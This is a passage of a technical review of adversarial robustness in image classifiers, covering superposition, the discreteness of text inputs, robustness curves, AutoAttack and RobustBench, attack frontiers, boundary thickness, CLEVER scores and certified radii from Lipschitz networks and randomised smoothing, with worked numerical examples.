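- Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes that were neither its source nor its target. The correlation with the actual changes was 0.89 with a layer of two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional network was also just 58.7 per cent accurate. Some correlation is inevitable in two dimensions, because a successful attack has so few directions in which to move the activations.
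- Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to describe activations with a small number of features at a time, on versions of ResNet-18. They reconstructed adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

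Gorton and Lewis can't directly change the amount of superposition in a real classifier, so they can't measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. Their autoencoder result also has another possible explanation. Adversarial training may make a network discard faint but predictive patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues' feature explanation suggests. The network could then be more robust because those patterns are gone, and have less superposition because it has fewer features to store.

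Superposition can't be a necessary cause of adversarial examples. A linear classifier that works directly on pixels has no hidden layer in which to store features, but Biggio and colleagues could still alter images of 3s so that one labeled them as 7s. Stevinson and colleagues also describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary.

### Why text has no continuous input path

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so there is no continuous path from one sentence to another. The label can also change from one sentence to the next without any sentence at which two classes tie, so the argument that every path between labels meets the decision boundary fails for text.

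Image files are discrete too, but neighbouring colour levels look the same to people, so a sequence of pictures can closely follow a continuous path. Text has no such fine scale. The number assigned to each token is only an index, so token 501 need not resemble token 500.

Researchers get around this by working with embeddings. The model's first step replaces each token with a vector, and the rest of the network is continuous in these vectors. Gradients, Jacobians and pullback metrics are therefore defined from that point on, and *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* carries a metric back through a transformer layer by layer. But few vectors correspond to text. Llama 3 8B, for example, has just over 128,000 token embeddings in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and no text produces the points between them.

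Suppose the embedding of "good" is at (0, 0), the nearest other token is at (3, 0), and the model's label changes at (1, 0). The minimal adversarial distance in embedding space is then 1. But the token nearest to (1, 0) is still "good", so converting the result back to text undoes the attack. The search has revealed something about the network's geometry that may not affect how the model labels any real sentence.

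"Imperceptible" also has no settled meaning for text. A reader can see every changed word, so a limit on changes has to use some other measure, such as the number of edits or whether the meaning stays the same. These two measures can give opposite results. Changing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", which reverses the meaning, but a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it changes every word.

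Changes of any size to embeddings or activations leave the text unchanged, so researchers can't base the perturbation budget on what people notice. They could instead compare the size of a change with the usual distance between the representations of ordinary sentences. They would have to do this separately for each model and layer, because the units are arbitrary. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged but makes every distance in that layer ten times as large.

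## Measuring robustness by distance to the boundary

Pixel values have the same scale for every model, unlike the activations of a hidden layer. Researchers can therefore compare two models by measuring how far the same pictures lie from each model's decision boundary. This distance varies greatly from picture to picture, so the comparison needs many pictures and a way to summarise their distances.

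### From distances to a curve

The robustness-perturbation curve includes every distance. Its height at a perturbation budget ε is

ρ(ε) = the share of test pictures whose minimal adversarial distance is greater than ε

The curve starts at the model's accuracy on clean pictures, because mislabelled pictures have a distance of zero, and it never rises as the budget grows.

Suppose two models both classify the same five pictures correctly. Model A's distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, and model B's are 0.55, 0.55, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6.

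| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.57 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 0% |

Just above a budget of 0.5, B leads by 100 per cent to 40. At 0.7, A leads by 40 per cent to zero.

The mean distance summarises the whole curve in one number. It equals the area under the curve, because each picture adds a strip one-fifth high and as wide as the picture's distance. A has the higher mean, 0.66 compared with 0.58 for B, but almost 40 per cent of A's area comes from the single picture at 1.3, and B has the higher median, 0.6 compared with 0.5. Which model is better depends on how large a change an attacker can make.

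Siedel and colleagues prefer to measure robustness by the mean distance to the boundary rather than by robust accuracy at one budget. A model that resists every perturbation up to just below the budget and a model that resists none both have a robust accuracy of zero, but their mean distances are very different. Few papers on defences report the mean distance.

For large networks, researchers have only upper bounds on these distances, from attacks, and lower bounds, from certificates. A curve drawn from attacks therefore lies on or above the true curve, and one drawn from certificates lies on or below it. *LiST* (2026) notes this for robust accuracy at a given budget.

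### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most published robust accuracies come from attacks at a single budget, so they are upper bounds, and a weak attack makes a model look better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to make this less likely. It runs four attacks that need no tuning:

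- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD with the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, their earlier minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures whose labels the previous ones failed to change. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

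Much of the difference came from the choice of loss. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0 per cent with the cross-entropy loss and 48.5 per cent with the DLR loss. With the same loss, replacing ordinary PGD with APGD lowered the average by only one or two percentage points.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. The leaderboard excludes models that have generally zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust.

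AutoAttack is the same for every model, so it can miss a weakness specific to one defence. Croce and colleagues therefore invite researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular model. If another attack gives a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the top model for each RobustBench test:

| Test | Accuracy on clean pictures | Robust accuracy |
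|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that removes small variations from the activations of a trained network. The best CIFAR-10 score in l-infinity on an early version of the leaderboard was 66.56 per cent. The current best, 75.28 per cent, is well below the limit of about 90 per cent that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people. The newest models in Bunzel's list date from 2024, so these are the leaderboard's records, and better results may exist elsewhere.

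Bunzel's main concern is that robust models have lower clean accuracy, which lowers the curve's starting point. He compared 184 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower for the CIFAR-10 l-infinity test, 8.5 for ImageNet and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. These averages are approximate because, for about half of the models, he had no published figure for an ordinary network of the same design and used the figure for a related design.

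### The attack frontier

AutoAttack does not show how much further a better attack would lower the result, and it tests only one budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues address both problems in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They ran a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks on 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 pictures for each model and norm. For each picture, they kept the shortest distance that any of the attacks found. These distances give the attack frontier, which is the lowest curve that the pool can produce.

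To score a single attack, they use the Attack Optimality Index from AttackBench, an earlier benchmark for comparing attacks:

index = (largest area − the attack's area) / (largest area − the frontier's area)

Each area is measured under a curve, up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. An attack that never succeeded would leave the largest possible area, which is that budget multiplied by the model's clean accuracy.

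Suppose the pool for model A consists of two attacks, P and Q. The frontier reaches zero at 1.3, so the largest area is 1.3.

| Attack | Distances found | Area | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Q | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Shorter of the two | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.66 | 1 |

The two attacks reach the frontier only when combined. An index of 1 means only that no other attack in the pool did better. If every attack in the pool overestimates a distance, the frontier overestimates it too.

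Running the whole pool at full length takes too long for routine use, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. They chose the attacks using 17 of the models and tested the ensembles on the other 13. The average index on those 13 stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17, so the selection was not specific to the models used to make it.

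They then compared the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 new models. To draw a curve for AutoAttack, they ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines.

| Norm | Ensemble as good or better over the whole curve | Ensemble as good or better at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
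| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower figure in the last column means a stronger attack. The ensembles are clearly stronger in l2. On one ImageNet model at the standard l2 budget, robust accuracy was 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent under the ensemble. In l-infinity, the norm that most defences target, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard budget.

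The whole-curve comparison favours the ensembles, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as they do. The comparison at the standard budget favours AutoAttack, which concentrates its search on that budget. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, only about 2,200 on that ImageNet model, because it stops working on a picture once the label changes. But the ensembles' l2 lead doesn't depend on the largest ensemble, because the 4,000-query version also matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard budget.

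Extra queries can only lower a model's curve, so an evaluator can sometimes reject a model early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, further queries on the new model can't put it ahead. This is a sensible basis for choosing the established model, but it doesn't prove that model is more robust, because an attack from outside the pool could still lower its curve.

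### Rankings across budgets and norms

To rank the defences, Scionis and colleagues define a second frontier. For each picture, they take the longest distance that any of the models achieves under the ensemble. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the curve for these longest distances.

If the distances for models A and B are listed in the same order for the same five pictures, the longer distances for each picture are 0.55, 0.55, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, with a mean of 0.78. The index is 0.66/0.78 = 0.85 for A and 0.58/0.78 = 0.74 for B. Because every model in a comparison has the same denominator, the index ranks models in the same order as their mean distances. It removes the need to choose a budget, but like the mean, it can rank A first even when the attacks that matter are those just above 0.5.

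The choice of budget strongly affected the real rankings. Under AutoAttack in l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as the budget varied. In l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Some of the budgets were far from the usual ones, so these shifts don't show that a small change in the standard budget would reorder the leaderboard.

The choice of norm mattered just as much. The table shows where four CIFAR-10 models ranked among the 20 by the Defense Optimality Index:

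| Norm used in training | Rank in l0 | Rank in l1 | Rank in l2 | Rank in l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| l1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| l2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| l-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

The top model in each norm had been trained against that norm. The l-infinity leader labelled 66.5 per cent of inputs correctly under AutoAttack at the standard l-infinity budget, but only 9.1 per cent at the standard l1 budget of 12. A model's leaderboard position therefore measures its resistance to only one kind of change.

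### Boundary thickness

Two models can have the same distance to the boundary but differ greatly in how their confidence changes along the way. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure this change along a straight segment between two inputs, usually a picture and an adversarial example made from it. At each point, they subtract the probability of the adversarial class from that of the original class. The boundary's thickness is the length of the part of the segment where this difference lies between two chosen values, such as 0 and 0.75, averaged over many segments.

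Suppose two models both change the label halfway along a segment 2 units long. In the first, the difference falls steadily from 1 to −1 over the whole segment, so it lies between 0.75 and 0 for a length of 0.75, which is the thickness. In the second, the difference stays at 1 for the first 0.9 units, falls steadily to −1 over the next 0.2, and stays there, so the thickness is only 0.075.

Yang and colleagues report that thicker boundaries are associated with greater robustness, and that several common training techniques make boundaries thicker. But thickness estimates a different property from the minimal adversarial distance, and does not bound that distance from above or below. It depends on the segments and thresholds chosen, and on the scale of the class scores. For example, multiplying all class scores by 20 makes the probabilities change more abruptly near the boundary, which makes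 the boundary thinner without changing any label.

### CLEVER

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates a lower bound on the distance without running an attack. It divides the margin by an estimate of L, the most that the margin can fall per unit of distance. Siedel and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Choose many random points within a given radius of the picture.
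2. Compute the length of the margin's gradient at each point.
3. Divide the points into batches and record the largest gradient in each.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, and take its upper limit as L.
5. Divide the margin by L.

In the toy model with margin x² + 4y² − 1, the input (2, 1) has a margin of 7. The steepest gradient within 1.41 of it has a length of about 19.7, so perfect sampling would give a lower bound of 7/19.7, or 0.35, while the true distance is 1.35. The bound is this low because the steepest gradients are on the side of the input away from the boundary, where no short adversarial path goes.

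Sampling can also cause an error in the other direction. If the margin drops sharply in a narrow strip that no sample hits, the estimate of L is too small and the CLEVER score can exceed the true distance. CLEVER therefore estimates a lower bound but does not guarantee one. Siedel and colleagues combined it with two attacks to try to bracket the true distance, but CLEVER did not meet their expectations.

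### Certified radii

A certified radius is the distance that a certificate covers, so unlike a CLEVER score it is a guaranteed lower bound. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to get one from a single run of a network designed for the purpose. If the vector of class scores can't move by more than L per unit of l2 distance, the certified radius is

margin / (L√2)

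The √2 appears because the margin is the difference between two scores. When the score vector moves by 1, the top score can fall by 1/√2 while the other rises by 1/√2, which lowers the margin by √2.

Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually too large to be useful. If each of 50 layers could double a distance, the product would be about 10¹⁵. Designers avoid this by building every layer so that it can't increase any distance, so L is at most 1. They often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Training must then produce large margins, because even with L = 1, tiny margins give certificates that are correct but too small to matter.

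*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies of this kind, using networks with up to two billion weights. Certified accuracy counts only pictures that the network labels correctly, because a certificate can also guarantee that a wrong label won't change.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean pictures | l2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% |
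| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, separate model | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

These radii are small. On a 224 by 224 picture, an l2 size of 36/255 means changing every colour value by less than a tenth of a grey level, or a single value by 36 levels. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy is large. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is 87.28 per cent accurate under attack at an l2 budget of 0.5, while the best certified model has a certified accuracy of 55.8 per cent at 0.42. Part of this gap may come from certified radii that are shorter than the true distances, and part from attacks that miss adversarial examples. The rest may be a real difference in robustness, since the two figures describe different networks.

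Randomised smoothing gives certificates for almost any classifier. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a picture, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. The result is a new, smoothed classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the condition for a certificate, from work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019): one label must have a probability above one half. If that probability is p, the certified l2 radius is

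σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

In a normal distribution, a share p of the values lies below the point that is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p is 90 per cent and 1.16 when p is 99 per cent.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels, in which all the other labels lie beyond a flat boundary. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the picture's side, the boundary is 1.28σ away. Moving the picture that far towards the boundary leaves only half the copies with the label. In any other arrangement, the picture can move at least as far before the label loses its majority. Persistence is also measured by counting noisy copies that keep a label, but it gives no such guarantee.

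Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on a sample and holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. If all 100 noisy copies in a sample get the same label, p is at least 93.3 per cent at that confidence, and the radius is 1.5σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 3.8σ. Larger radii therefore take far more computation. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it.

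Noise makes pictures harder to classify, so recent versions first remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy pictures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, certified 71 per cent of ImageNet pictures this way at an l2 radius of 0.5. Hu and colleagues certified only 41.2 per cent at a smaller radius of 0.14, but their guarantee is not probabilistic and takes a single run of the network. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) certifies 92.0 per cent of digits at a radius of 1.25, up from 89.8 per cent for the best earlier method it tested.

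### Visibility, untested attacks and other changes

None of these numbers measures what a person sees, so they can favor a model whose output stays the same despite visible changes. Croce and colleagues chose standard budgets meant to leave a picture's true class unchanged, but a whole curve extends to much larger perturbations. If a model still outputs "goldfinch" after Tramèr and colleagues have replaced the bird with a pineapple, it is wrong, but its minimal adversarial distance is longer, which raises its mean distance and its Defense Optimality Index.

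Untried attacks might show that the upper bounds are too high, but they don't affect the certificates. The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* contains only attacks that use gradients, so it can overestimate the distances for a model with masked gradients. AutoAttack is less prone to this problem because one of its four attacks, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, but an attack outside the set might still find smaller distances.

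Certificates have no such gap inside their radius, but they cover only changes that are small in the chosen norm. The one-pixel slide of a half-black, half-white picture has an l2 size of about 26, far outside any of the certified radii above. Attacks with a fixed norm budget miss such changes for the same reason.

A high robustness score doesn't show that a model divides pictures into classes as people do. Reznik and colleagues compared human viewers with 17 additional robust models, all from the top 24 in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking. Even among these models, higher robust accuracy wasn't associated with closer agreement with the viewers.
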